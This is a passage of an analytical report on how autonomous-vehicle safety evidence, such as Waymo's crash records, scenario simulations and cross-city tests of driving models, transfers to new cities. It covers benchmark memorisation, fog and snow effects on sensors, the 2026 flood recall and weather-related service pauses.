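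Passing the test in every scenario group can transfer to a new city more easily than a crash rate. If the ADS crashes less often than the model driver in each group, it also does so under any mixture of those groups, so nobody has to measure the new city's traffic. The groups still have to be narrow, because Waymo doesn't require the ADS to outperform the model driver in every variation within a group. A city with more of the variations where the ADS does worse could reverse the group's result.

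This can happen with any broad type. In the worked example, suppose the crash probability in a pedestrian encounter is 0.001 by day and 0.006 at night. If a fifth of these encounters happen at night in the source area, the average is the 0.002 from the table. If three-fifths happen at night in the target area, the average doubles to 0.004 and the predicted total rises from 0.85 to 1.15. Splitting the type into day and night fixes this, and testers can run as many simulations of each half as they like, which they can't do with a road record. But the split leaves the pilot with less data on each type, since its 15 pedestrian encounters become perhaps nine at night and six by day.

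### The University of Michigan's simulated traffic

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two tests that an outside body could run without access to an operator's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised the work as two papers, *Part I* on the method and *Part II* on the results. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in a simulation of the university's test town, assuming an ODD of city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather.

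The first test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For cut-ins, the team took 11,701 real examples from a public data set and sorted possible cases by how hard the ADS would have to brake. A high-risk case requires harder braking than about 99% of the human responses in that data. The team ran each chosen case three times and counted any collision as a failure.

Autoware passed the tests for six of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of test cases and oncoming vehicles that drifted into its lane in 71%. The team left out trivial cases and chose more of the dangerous ones, so multiplying these percentages by a city's encounter rates would overestimate its crash rate, perhaps enormously. Reweighting the results to a new city therefore requires weights for the cases within each encounter type as well as for the types themselves.

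The second test already includes that weighting. Autoware drives whole trips among simulated vehicles that behave dangerously much more often than real drivers do, and an importance weight on each crash corrects for this. Liu and colleagues estimated one crash per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. That estimate applies to Autoware, not to commercial systems such as Waymo's.

The simulator's validation is the more useful result for transfer. Its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was close to that of Ann Arbor, the university's home city. But the study had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waits at signals. Matching human crash rates also doesn't establish that simulated drivers react to an ADS as real ones would. To apply the test to another city, an assessor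 would have to rebuild the simulated traffic from that city's data and repeat the checks.

### Checking a simulator against rare crashes

Zhao and colleagues propose a formal check of whether a simulator is close enough to real driving. In their example, 500 real scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes, and the testers can go on to 50,000 runs.

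The check is weak for crashes. If the true crash probability for a pedestrian stepping out is 0.002, then 500 real encounters would include no crash at all 37% of the time. In that case, a simulator in which the ADS never crashed would match the data perfectly. Collecting 500 such encounters in the example's source area would take 25 million miles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that trust in a simulator must also depend on its physical models and how carefully its developers built it.

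Drivers in a new city may also behave differently. If the simulated drivers are modeled on Phoenix traffic, they will brake like Phoenix drivers in any city, and the calculation will miss any conditional shift. A pilot can partly correct this. The 300 cases of hard braking in the example are enough to compare typical local braking with the simulator's, but the hardest 1%, which matter most for crashes, would be only three events.

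### Counting encounters before launch

A human driver in the pilot car is good enough for counting pedestrians or red-light runners, who would mostly behave the same around any car. Counting cut-ins correctly requires a supervised ADS, because whether other drivers cut in depends more on how the car drives.

Waymo has used supervised driving to estimate exposure and failures together. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", in which the ADS drives on public roads and Waymo simulates only the moments when the human took over. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the simulation starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and runs the software version that was on the car. If the car's simulated path overlaps another road user's recorded path, Waymo models how that person would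 have reacted.

Counting crashes in a pilot requires no list of scenario types, because the vehicles encounter the new city's actual mix of traffic. But a short pilot yields few crashes. At 0.85 crashes per million miles, the expected number in 100,000 miles would be 0.085, including simulated crashes. The same pilot provides more data for estimating scenario weights, because encounters are far more common than crashes.

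*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure how closely a test suite matches an area when the area's true mix of driving conditions is known only from a sample. The analyst sorts driving into 32 combinations of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, guesses each combination's share, and gives a range for how many observations the guess is worth. The analyst then updates the guess with counts from the target area and calculates the total variation distance between the suite and the area at each end of the range. A wide gap between the two distances means that the area needs more observation.

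In the synthetic example, a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately oversamples bad weather, night and heavy traffic ends up 0.0011 to 0.0045 from the target, a mismatch below 0.5%. The distance quadruples as the weight given to the guess rises from 5 observations to 20, as it would if the target counts had the same proportions as the suite and only the guess separated them. The example illustrates the calculation but provides no evidence that such a suite would match a real city.

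A distance of this kind also counts common scenarios more than dangerous ones. In the worked example, pedestrians make up 2.9% of the target's encounters and 35% of its crashes. A suite with no pedestrians that otherwise matched the target perfectly would be only 0.029 away from it. With reweighting, the suite's overall mix doesn't need to match the city's. It can contain as many pedestrians as the testers like, as long as it includes every type of encounter and the cases within each type are realistic or have weights.

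### Scenarios nobody listed

A scenario type missing from the list contributes nothing to the sum, so every omission makes the predicted crash rate too low. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on how to find dangerous scenarios. They describe the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite and know of no method that completely defines an ODD. ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios as a separate task. For this task, according to Betschinske and colleagues, it recommends exploring real roads and running fleets for long periods.

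Even known types can be missing from a test. The Michigan team's 14 skills cover the crash types behind only 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. A list drawn from human crashes may also omit ordinary situations in which only an ADS would fail. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

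An operator can estimate the size of the omission by doing the same sum for the source area and comparing the result with the actual crash count. In the worked example, the sum predicts 49 crashes over 100 million source miles. Suppose the fleet actually had 70. If the other 21 were of types missing from the list, and these types are equally common in both cities, the target rate rises from 0.85 to 1.06 crashes per million miles. If the simulator instead underestimates every crash probability by the same factor, the target rate is 1.21. Reading the 70 crash reports would help to separate the two explanations, because crashes that fit none of the five types suggest that the list is incomplete, while more crashes of the five types than predicted suggest that the simulator's probabilities are too low. Neither correction accounts for a scenario that occurs only in the new city.

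## Driving models tested in cities they were not trained on

Reweighting assumes that a system's chance of crashing in each type of scenario stays the same in the new city. Researchers can test assumptions like this by training an experimental driving model on recordings from one city and running it in another.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on driving in Boston and tested it on Singapore, where people drive on the opposite side of the road. The model learned to imitate human drivers from 3,200 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, about eight hours in all. It received the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes and learned to choose the moves the drivers had made. The team then ran it in a simulator on test scenes from Singapore and counted how often a vehicle reached its goal in time.

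| How the model learned | Reached the goal in Singapore |
|---|---|
| No learning, constant speed | 19% |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% |
| Imitation of Boston drivers, then self-play on Singapore's map | 87% to 94% |

The Boston model failed in 58 of every 100 scenes, but the same method still failed in 45 when it learned from Singapore's own drivers. The change of city therefore accounts for about 13 of the 58 failures. Most of the rest presumably come from a simple method and very little data.

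In self-play, copies of the model drive around one another in simulated streets, with a reward for reaching their goals and penalties for colliding, leaving the road, or straying from what the model learned from Boston's drivers. The team needed Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of its drivers. The share of scenes in which a vehicle left the road fell from 36% to 0.9%, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Self-play on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore, so most of the gain came from the local map.

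Even the lower collision rate, 0.7%, is far higher than the rates in road records. A nine-second scene at 20 mph covers 0.05 miles, so 0.7% is about one collision every 7 miles. The experiment also provides little evidence about local drivers, because the model controlled every moving vehicle in the main test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving culture, and they don't claim that the model is ready for real roads.

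### One network from camera to path

The traditional design for a self-driving car uses separate modules to detect objects from sensor data, predict where they will go and plan a path. An end-to-end model does all of this in one network, which takes in camera images, sometimes with laser scans, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Engineers train it largely on recordings of human driving.

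End-to-end models are attractive for expansion because nobody has to write rules for each city. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) argue that collecting and labelling data for every city is infeasible, so a model must be able to drive in cities it has never seen without retraining ("zero-shot"). Their results give some support to using a single general model. A standard network trained on both Boston and Singapore had an average path error of 0.69 metres, compared with 0.60 for a Boston specialist in Boston and 0.87 for a Singapore specialist in Singapore. It also had fewer collisions than either specialist.

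A city left out of the training data is a harder test. Three groups have trained end-to-end models only on data from Boston and tested them on data from Singapore, using nuScenes, a public set of about 1,000 recorded scenes from the two cities. Their papers are the one by Naeinian and colleagues, *RoCA* by Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), and *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026). The model proposes a path for the next three seconds. The path error is the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took, and a collision means that the proposed path overlaps another road user. No car follows the proposed path, so the collision figures are not crash rates.

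| Model trained in Boston | Tested in Boston: path error, collisions | Tested in Singapore: path error, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| LAW, standard image network (Naeinian and colleagues) | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% |
| LAW, image network pretrained on driving scenes (Naeinian and colleagues) | 0.79 m, 0.65% | 0.95 m, 0.49% |
| VAD-T (Yasarla and colleagues) | none | 1.25 m, 0.43% |
| SparseDrive-S (Yasarla and colleagues) | none | 0.90 m, 0.17% |
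| SparseDrive (*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*) | 0.61 m, 0.01% | 1.06 to 1.32 m, 0.10% to 0.51% |

When models trained in Boston are tested in Singapore, their path error grows by as little as 20% or to almost ten times its original size, so no single figure describes the loss in performance. The 19-fold rise in collisions in the first row comes from one network. From Singapore to Boston, that network's path error grew by only 28%, but another network's grew more than sevenfold. A June version of the abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* is worded differently and omits the 19-fold figure.

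The second row shows the best of 18 alternatives that Naeinian and colleagues tried. But when they trained it in Singapore, its path error there was 2.50 metres, nearly three times the standard network's. Its pretraining also used images from nuScenes, which covers both cities, so those images may have included Singapore's streets. On NAVSIM, a different benchmark, similar pretraining improved scores by at most 4%.

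In the last row, the collision rate in Singapore's Holland Village district was five times the rate in Queenstown, so a single forecast for Singapore would have been wrong for at least one of them. The comparison with Boston is less informative because the validation part of nuScenes has roughly 6,000 samples (single moments from its recorded scenes), and 0.01% of those is less than one sample.

Yasarla and colleagues don't report how their Boston-trained models did in Boston, so their table doesn't show how much the change of city worsened performance. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a benchmark that avoids this problem by comparing a model trained only in Singapore with one trained on both cities. In Yasarla and colleagues' tests, retraining SparseDrive-S on all the Singapore training data cut its path error from 0.90 to 0.54 metres, but a random 5% of the data cut it only to 0.89 and 15% to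 0.82. With either small sample, the collision rate was slightly higher than with no local data. Small amounts of local data helped more in the move from Singapore to Boston.

### Remembering the streets

A model can also do well in a city because it has memorised the place. NAVSIM scores short planned drives from 0 to 100 for staying on the road, avoiding collisions and making progress, using recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the scenes again so that training and test scenes came from different parts of each city. They trained each model once on the old split and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither was trained on.

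Three models that use cameras scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower with the new division of training and test data, compared with 1.5 points for a model without sensors. The loss was concentrated at places where a drive in the old training set had passed. DiffusionDrive, one of the three, lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the old division drew roads that no camera could see almost as accurately as visible ones.

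On nuScenes, a similar split raised SparseDrive's collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%, even though the training data still included both cities. Some of the drop in performance between Boston and Singapore may therefore come from unfamiliar streets, which a model would also encounter in a new district of Boston.

Memorizing streets helps a fleet that drives them every day, but any benefit disappears when the fleet moves to a new area. An operator could regain that benefit by driving and mapping the new area first, but this would not show how other drivers will react to its cars.

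In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) doubt that memorised locations explain the scores. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DrivoR, another of the three camera models, and tested it there on NAVSIM's second version. It scored 42.7 when trained without Pittsburgh and 39.0 when trained with it. Poh and colleagues repeated the test with DiffusionDrive and one other model on recorded scenes, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point elsewhere.

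The two tests give the model different views. The second version of NAVSIM adds computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded route, where remembering the route may help less, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether their effect persists there. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference in results, since DrivoR lost 3.4 points on their new division. Removing data also raised the score by 3.7 points, which suggests that scores on this test vary by several points for other reasons.

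In another experiment, Löwens and colleagues cut off DrivoR's cameras and gave it information stored from earlier drives past the same spot, along with its own speed, acceleration and route command. It had no view of the current traffic, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIM's first version, compared with 93.7 with cameras. Each test lasts only four seconds, and if the car is already braking at the start, that reveals much of what the human driver was about to do. In a different simulator with artificially inserted road users, the version without cameras scored 28.1 and the one with cameras 53.8. If a model can nearly match the best scores on a benchmark without seeing other traffic, a good score on it in a new city is weak evidence that the model can handle the drivers there.

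Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, describe a platform that aims to put 19 sets of vehicle tracks, from 59 sites in eight countries, into a common format. They warn that studies define traffic conflicts, or near misses, differently and use different thresholds. A model that classifies conflicts could therefore do worse in a second city just because the researchers there used a different definition or threshold.

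### What a tour of many cities can measure

Companies can train on far more than eight hours of driving, so these experiments probably underestimate what a large model can do. In 2025, Wayve, a British company that builds general driving models, published an account of a 500-city tour. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that a large model can drive without retraining in cities similar enough to those in its training data, but say that cities with very different traffic still require local recordings. They describe local data collection as current practice and cite Waymo's 2025 plan to begin in Tokyo with human drivers. Tesla instead sold a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for use across the United States in 2025, with the customer responsible for watching the road.

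Drives like these can support the claim that a model can drive in a new city without retraining, but establishing its rate of serious crashes there takes far more evidence. If a company drove 100 supervised miles in each of 500 cities, it would cover 50,000 miles. At Waymo's combined human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A system that crashed five times as often would still have a 39% chance of covering it without an injury crash, even if no supervisor ever intervened. Because supervisors do intervene, a record with no injury crashes is even weaker evidence of safety.

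To show that it beat the combined benchmark, the company would need to drive about 800,000 miles without a supervisor or an injury crash, or 1,600 miles per city. This would be evidence about the average across the 500 cities. One city could still be several times worse than the rest, because 1,600 miles is too few to reveal it.

### Can generality replace local validation?

Supporters of general models can point out that Waymo's evidence covers only five cities. A model that drove in 500 varied cities with similar results would give a much better idea of how much safety varies from place to place. If each city counted as a success or a failure, 500 successes would be compatible only with a process that succeeds more than 99% of the time, while five successes would be compatible with one that succeeds only about half the time. This calculation assumes that the next city resembles the 500,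 which is easier to believe if they include cities with left-hand traffic, narrow old centres and northern winters.

Training on several cities should also leave fewer gaps in the data, since a condition missing in one city will often occur in another. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) makes a related claim in its title, for models that learn to predict driving scenes. The losses when models moved between Boston and Singapore don't refute this argument, because each of those models was trained on a single city. Using one model in every city also lets engineers fix a fault found in one city for all of them.

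The main objection is that supervised drives mostly record common errors, such as hesitating at a junction or drifting out of a lane, rather than injury crashes. If supervisors took over once every 100 miles, a million miles would give 10,000 takeovers, while Waymo's driverless cars have 0.67 injury crashes over the same distance. The rates of common errors and crashes can also change by very different amounts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, self-play on the local map made leaving the road 40 times rarer but collisions only about 6 times rarer. Judging the model by its most common failure would have greatly overestimated the reduction in collisions.

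End-to-end models also make it harder to check the steps between perception and steering. With separate modules, an assessor can measure how often the car misses a pedestrian or misplaces a lane in a new city, and these errors are common enough to count within weeks. Some end-to-end models produce a map as a by-product, but Poh and colleagues found that models can drive well with poor maps, and that their models produced some of their best maps from memory. DrivoR produces no map. An assessor can still run the whole model through scenario tests, but a failure there is harder to trace to a cause, which makes it harder to tell whether a fix will work in other cities.

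An operator could test both arguments by forecasting its crash rates in new cities. It would freeze one version of its model and drive it under supervision in ten of them. Before removing the supervisors, it would publish a predicted injury crash rate for each city, with a range. The important result would be how much the actual rates vary between cities. Waymo's record is consistent with a standard deviation between cities of 0.10 injury crashes per million miles, in which case its rate in an unseen city would almost certainly be lower than every human benchmark in Waymo's table. But the record is also consistent with a standard deviation of 0.56, in which case the rate might not be lower than Phoenix's benchmark.

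By a rough calculation, 10 million driverless miles in each of the ten cities would be enough to distinguish these two values about 80% of the time. If the spread were small and the supervised error rates also ranked the cities correctly, a short supervised trial could replace much of the local record. If cities with the same supervised error rate had injury crash rates that differed severalfold, each new city would need its own validation, no matter how many other cities the model had driven in.

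At Waymo's recent pace in Atlanta, driving the test's 10 million miles would take about nine months, and the operator would have to leave the model unchanged throughout. The test would also answer the question only for injury crashes, because crashes with serious injuries are too rare. At Waymo's rate, about one would occur in 100 million miles.

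## Snow, heavy rain and fog

A model could drive well in ten new cities without ever driving in a snowstorm. Snow is the clearest support gap in a crash record from cities that get almost none, and Denver gets 57 inches in an average year, according to The Colorado Sun. Heavy rain and fog occur in the cities where Waymo has driven most, but the worst storms are rare there. In 2026 Waymo's cars got stuck on flooded streets in several cities, including San Francisco, where the company has one of its longest records.

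### What fog and snow do to the sensors

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Fog droplets are wider than the wavelength of the laser light, so they scatter some of each pulse on the way out and more on the way back. Write α for the rate at which light is lost per metre and R for the distance to a large object. The strength of the returning signal is then proportional to

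e^(−2αR) / R²

Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast, which makes the extinction coefficient α about 3 divided by the visibility. If a lidar can detect an object up to 200 metres away in clear air, its range R in fog satisfies R × e^(αR) = 200. In a camera image, an object at distance R keeps a fraction e^(−αR) of its contrast.

| Visibility in fog | Lidar range | Contrast left for a camera at that range |
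|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 106 m | 53% |
| 200 m | 70 m | 35% |
| 100 m | 48 m | 24% |
| 50 m | 31 m | 16% |

These figures come from the formula and the assumed 200 metres, not from a test of any product. They are optimistic, because light that bounces straight back from nearby droplets, snowflakes or spray from the car ahead can also register as an object. Engineers can filter out these false returns, but a stricter filter is more likely to delete a real object, such as a thin pole or a distant pedestrian.

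Fog weakens lidar and cameras at the same time, so an assessor can't treat them as independent backups. Radar keeps most of its range in fog because its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet. Heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does, since large raindrops are about as wide as the waves are long. Radar gives a much coarser picture than lidar, and it can't detect the text on a sign or lane markings.

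Snow can also cover the sensors. Morteza Lahijanian, who works on algorithms for autonomous systems at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked in The Denver Gazette (2025) how Waymo's cars would read signs under snow and whether hail could damage the sensors on the roof. KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) describes a partial answer, a cleaning system that keeps snow and ice off the sensors. Waymo says the system includes heating elements.

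Snow hides lane markings too. An ADS can locate the lanes from a detailed map, but drivers on a snowy road often follow the tyre tracks of the cars in front, which may run between two mapped lanes. An ADS that keeps to its map could then be driving where other drivers don't expect it.

### Grip and other drivers

Once the brakes are fully applied, a car travelling at speed v stops in a distance of v² / (2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. The values of μ below are typical round numbers, and real roads vary widely.

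| Surface | Friction μ | Braking distance from 25 mph | Braking distance from 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 9 m | 23 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 13 m | 33 m |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 25 m | 65 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 64 m | 163 m |

A car can compensate for reduced grip by slowing down. If it needs 23 metres to stop from 40 mph on a dry road, it can stop in the same distance from about 24 mph on packed snow or about 15 mph on ice.

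Bad conditions can also occur together. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, the lidar in the example detects an object at 31 metres, but a car travelling at 40 mph on a wet road needs 33 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. On dry asphalt, the car could just stop in time. A test programme that covers fog only on dry roads and rain only in clear air could miss this hazard.

Slippery roads probably make front-to-rear crashes more common, and an ADS cannot control the speed of the car behind it. These crashes are already almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. As an illustration, if snow tripled front-to-rear injury crashes for both human drivers and Waymo and left every other type unchanged, Waymo's rate ratio across its five cities would rise from 0.18 to 0.26, even though its advantage within each crash type had not changed. Cars also slide off the road in snow, and Waymo's 97% reduction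 in single-vehicle injury crashes was measured on roads without snow.

Pedestrians also behave differently in snow. They walk in the road when nobody has cleared the pavement, and high snowbanks hide them until they step out. The ADS therefore has to handle an unfamiliar road surface and unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour at the same time.

### Simulated weather

Engineers can use the fog formula to simulate fog in a lidar recording from a clear day. They multiply the strength of each return by e^(−2αR), delete returns too faint to detect and add false returns near the car. They can then run the perception software on the altered recording and count how many pedestrians it misses. The test is inexpensive, and the pedestrians' positions are already known from the original recording.

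Adding simulated weather to recordings made on dry, clear days is better suited to testing perception than driving, because the other cars keep their dry-weather speeds and gaps. Unless engineers also model friction and change how the other drivers behave, the simulated storm will be easier to drive in than a real one. Using a uniform fog density (α) also leaves out patchy fog and dirt on the lens.

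Driving in real snow can test the perception part of a snow simulation fairly quickly. Missed detections are common enough to count over a few thousand miles, so testers can compare their rate in real and simulated snow for objects at the same distances. Crashes are too rare to compare this way over so few miles.

### How much more dangerous snow is for people

Human drivers generally crash more often per mile in rain and snow, and the increase tends to be larger for minor crashes than for deadly ones. Lower speeds explain much of the difference. A car that slows from 40 to 25 mph has 61% less kinetic energy, so its crashes are usually milder. A human benchmark for snow therefore needs a separate figure for each level of severity, because one based only on property-damage crashes would overstate the risk of death.

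Mileage data are missing for snow, as they are for rain and darkness, and crash counts alone are misleading because many people stay at home on snowy days. If snow halves traffic and the number of injury crashes is the same as on a dry day, the rate of injury crashes per mile is twice as high. The people who still drive may also be more confident, or have better tyres, than those who stay at home.

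An annual comparison would barely test an ADS's driving in snow. Suppose a fleet in a new city drives a tenth of its miles on snow and has Waymo's combined rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on the rest. Its annual rate would stay below Phoenix's human benchmark of 1.95, the lowest of the five, unless its rate in snow reached 13.5, which is 20 times its usual rate. A regulator who wants to know about snow has to ask for the snow miles and crashes separately.

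### Waymo's winter testing

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares its cars for winter. Its engineers distinguish conditions such as light dustings, whiteouts, slush, tyre tracks and icy patches. By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also shares weather data with the rest of the fleet in its city. Engineers make cars lose traction on ice at closed test sites and use simulation for rare events, such as the snowstorm that hit New Orleans the previous winter.

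This evidence is the right kind to address a support gap because it comes from snow rather than Phoenix, but tens of thousands of miles are too few to estimate a crash rate. Even over 100,000 miles, human drivers would be expected to have only 0.38 injury crashes at Waymo's combined benchmark rate, or 1.1 if snow tripled that rate.

Waymo tested in more cities in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Hunt (2026) describes footage that Waymo released in March from six snowy locations, including Philadelphia, New York, Denver and Detroit. In the Philadelphia footage the car is on a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, and conditions in the other three cities are harder. In December, Waymo had moved from manual driving in Philadelphia to autonomous driving with a person at the wheel. It was also adjusting how it charges its cars in freezing weather and where it drops riders off when snowbanks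 are in the way.

Denver's winter was warm and dry, Fish (2026) reported in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, so Waymo got less practice there than it might have hoped. The company said it was still on schedule because its cars had driven in snow elsewhere.

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Denver on 1 September, according to *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (Blyn, 2026). The service area covers about 60 square miles and excludes the airport. KUNC also reports that a Waymo drove past barricades into a Denver farmers' market, injuring no one, in an incident unrelated to weather. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, praised Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists, but told the station "We'll see" about whether its cars would be safer in Denver's bad weather and roadworks.

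On 23 November, almost three months after the Denver opening, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions. A company can reasonably open a city in September before finishing its winter tests, as long as it stops carrying riders when it snows. In that case, the launch supports a safety claim about Denver in dry weather but leaves open whether the vehicles are safe there in January.

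### What a car learns in Minneapolis

When Fish asked about the mild winter, Waymo replied that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet, whether it is driving through snow in Minneapolis or freezing temperatures in Florida. The argument is partly right. The cars share software, packed snow with a given friction lengthens braking distance equally in Minneapolis and Denver, and snowflakes scatter laser pulses the same way in both cities. Training on Minneapolis snow should make Denver's cars better at seeing and braking in snow.

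Other parts of winter driving vary by city. Cities differ in which streets they plough first and which roads they close. Denver's snow often melts in the sun and refreezes overnight, so a street can be wet at noon and icy by evening. Drivers in Minneapolis may be more used to snow than drivers in a city where it rarely settles. Waymo seems to accept some of this, since a company representative told Hunt that it was learning "how each city responds to snow".

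Shared learning also doesn't show how safe the updated software is. If a Minneapolis car slides at a junction and engineers retrain the software, every car gets the change, but nobody knows how often the new version slides until it has driven enough miles in snow. The argument mainly gives a reason to expect improvement. To forecast safety in the next snowy city, Waymo would need crash or failure rates from several others.

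Faults spread through the fleet in the same way, and the floods of 2026 test how well a lesson from one city protects the others.

### Flooded roads and the recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek.

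The sensors had therefore worked, at least in part, but the decision that followed was wrong. Better detection in fog or rain would not have prevented this. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. By then, the company's vehicles had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. More driving in dry weather would not have exposed the defect, because it appears only when a car meets deep water on a higher-speed road.

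On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation for its whole fleet, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, shows that a final remedy was still in development and that the agency required an amended report describing it. Waymo thus narrowed its claim about where its cars can drive within hours, but improving how they drive took much longer.

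The narrower scope failed its first hard test a month later, when a storm hit Atlanta during the evening rush on 20 May. One weather station measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours (AccuWeather, *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month*, 2026). Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Another car got stuck three times while carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), and a trip that should have taken 20 minutes lasted two and a half hours.

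Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. It resumed service there after about a week. It had also paused in Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, and San Antonio did not reopen until September. By then Waymo had updated its software, including the ability to detect floodwater, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). By Waymo's account, the April car had already detected floodwater, so the update presumably improved either the detection or the response to it.

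Waymo next paused its service in San Francisco, at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets around the bay. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car blocking a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle park and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a third stopped in the middle of a road and its rider was told to stay inside. Both outlets describe blocked streets and no injuries.

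If all of Waymo's cars had the September update, it didn't keep them moving. It may have made them safer, because a car that stops at the water's edge is less likely to end up in a creek, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. Injury figures don't count stalled cars that hurt nobody, so the Bay Area's very low injury rate doesn't show how the fleet behaves when streets there flood.

### Stopping the service

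Five days after the November flooding, Waymo paused service in the Bay Area again, this time before the storm arrived. Forecasters expected severe rain along with the year's highest tides, and WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause was to begin at 4 a.m. on a Monday. Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again* reports that the company had also suspended rides at Christmas 2025 because of a flash flood warning.

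Stopping service in bad weather narrows the safety claim. If Denver's robotaxis never drive in snow, the claim doesn't need evidence about how they drive in it, and leaving snow out of the target conditions closes the support gap. This is easier to defend than any statistical method for borrowing miles from Phoenix. But people who would have taken a robotaxi may drive themselves through the storm, and any crashes they have will not appear in the ADS's own record.

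The policy depends on stopping the service in time. A trigger based on official warnings worked at Christmas 2025 but was too slow in Atlanta. A more cautious trigger, such as any forecast of heavy rain, would catch more storms but would also shut down the service on many days when nothing happened. The decision will come up often in Denver, where 57 inches of snow a year fall in many separate storms. Forecasts can also be wrong by hours.

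Even a good trigger for suspending service leaves cars on the road when the weather turns. Each has to finish its trip or find somewhere safe to stop in the conditions the company wanted to avoid. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that European rules require a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a state of minimal risk when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. But pulling over on ice takes the same grip and vision as driving on it, and a snowbank may fill the place where the car would normally stop. An operator that plans to suspend service in snow therefore still needs evidence that its cars can drive a few miles in it.

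The claim that a car can safely drive those few miles is narrower than the claim that it can run a full winter service, and testers can check it directly. They can start a supervised car on a trip, wait for snow, order it to stop somewhere safe, and record how far it drives and where it stops. The car fails if it blocks a lane or slides. Unlike injury crashes, these failures are common enough to measure in hundreds of trials.

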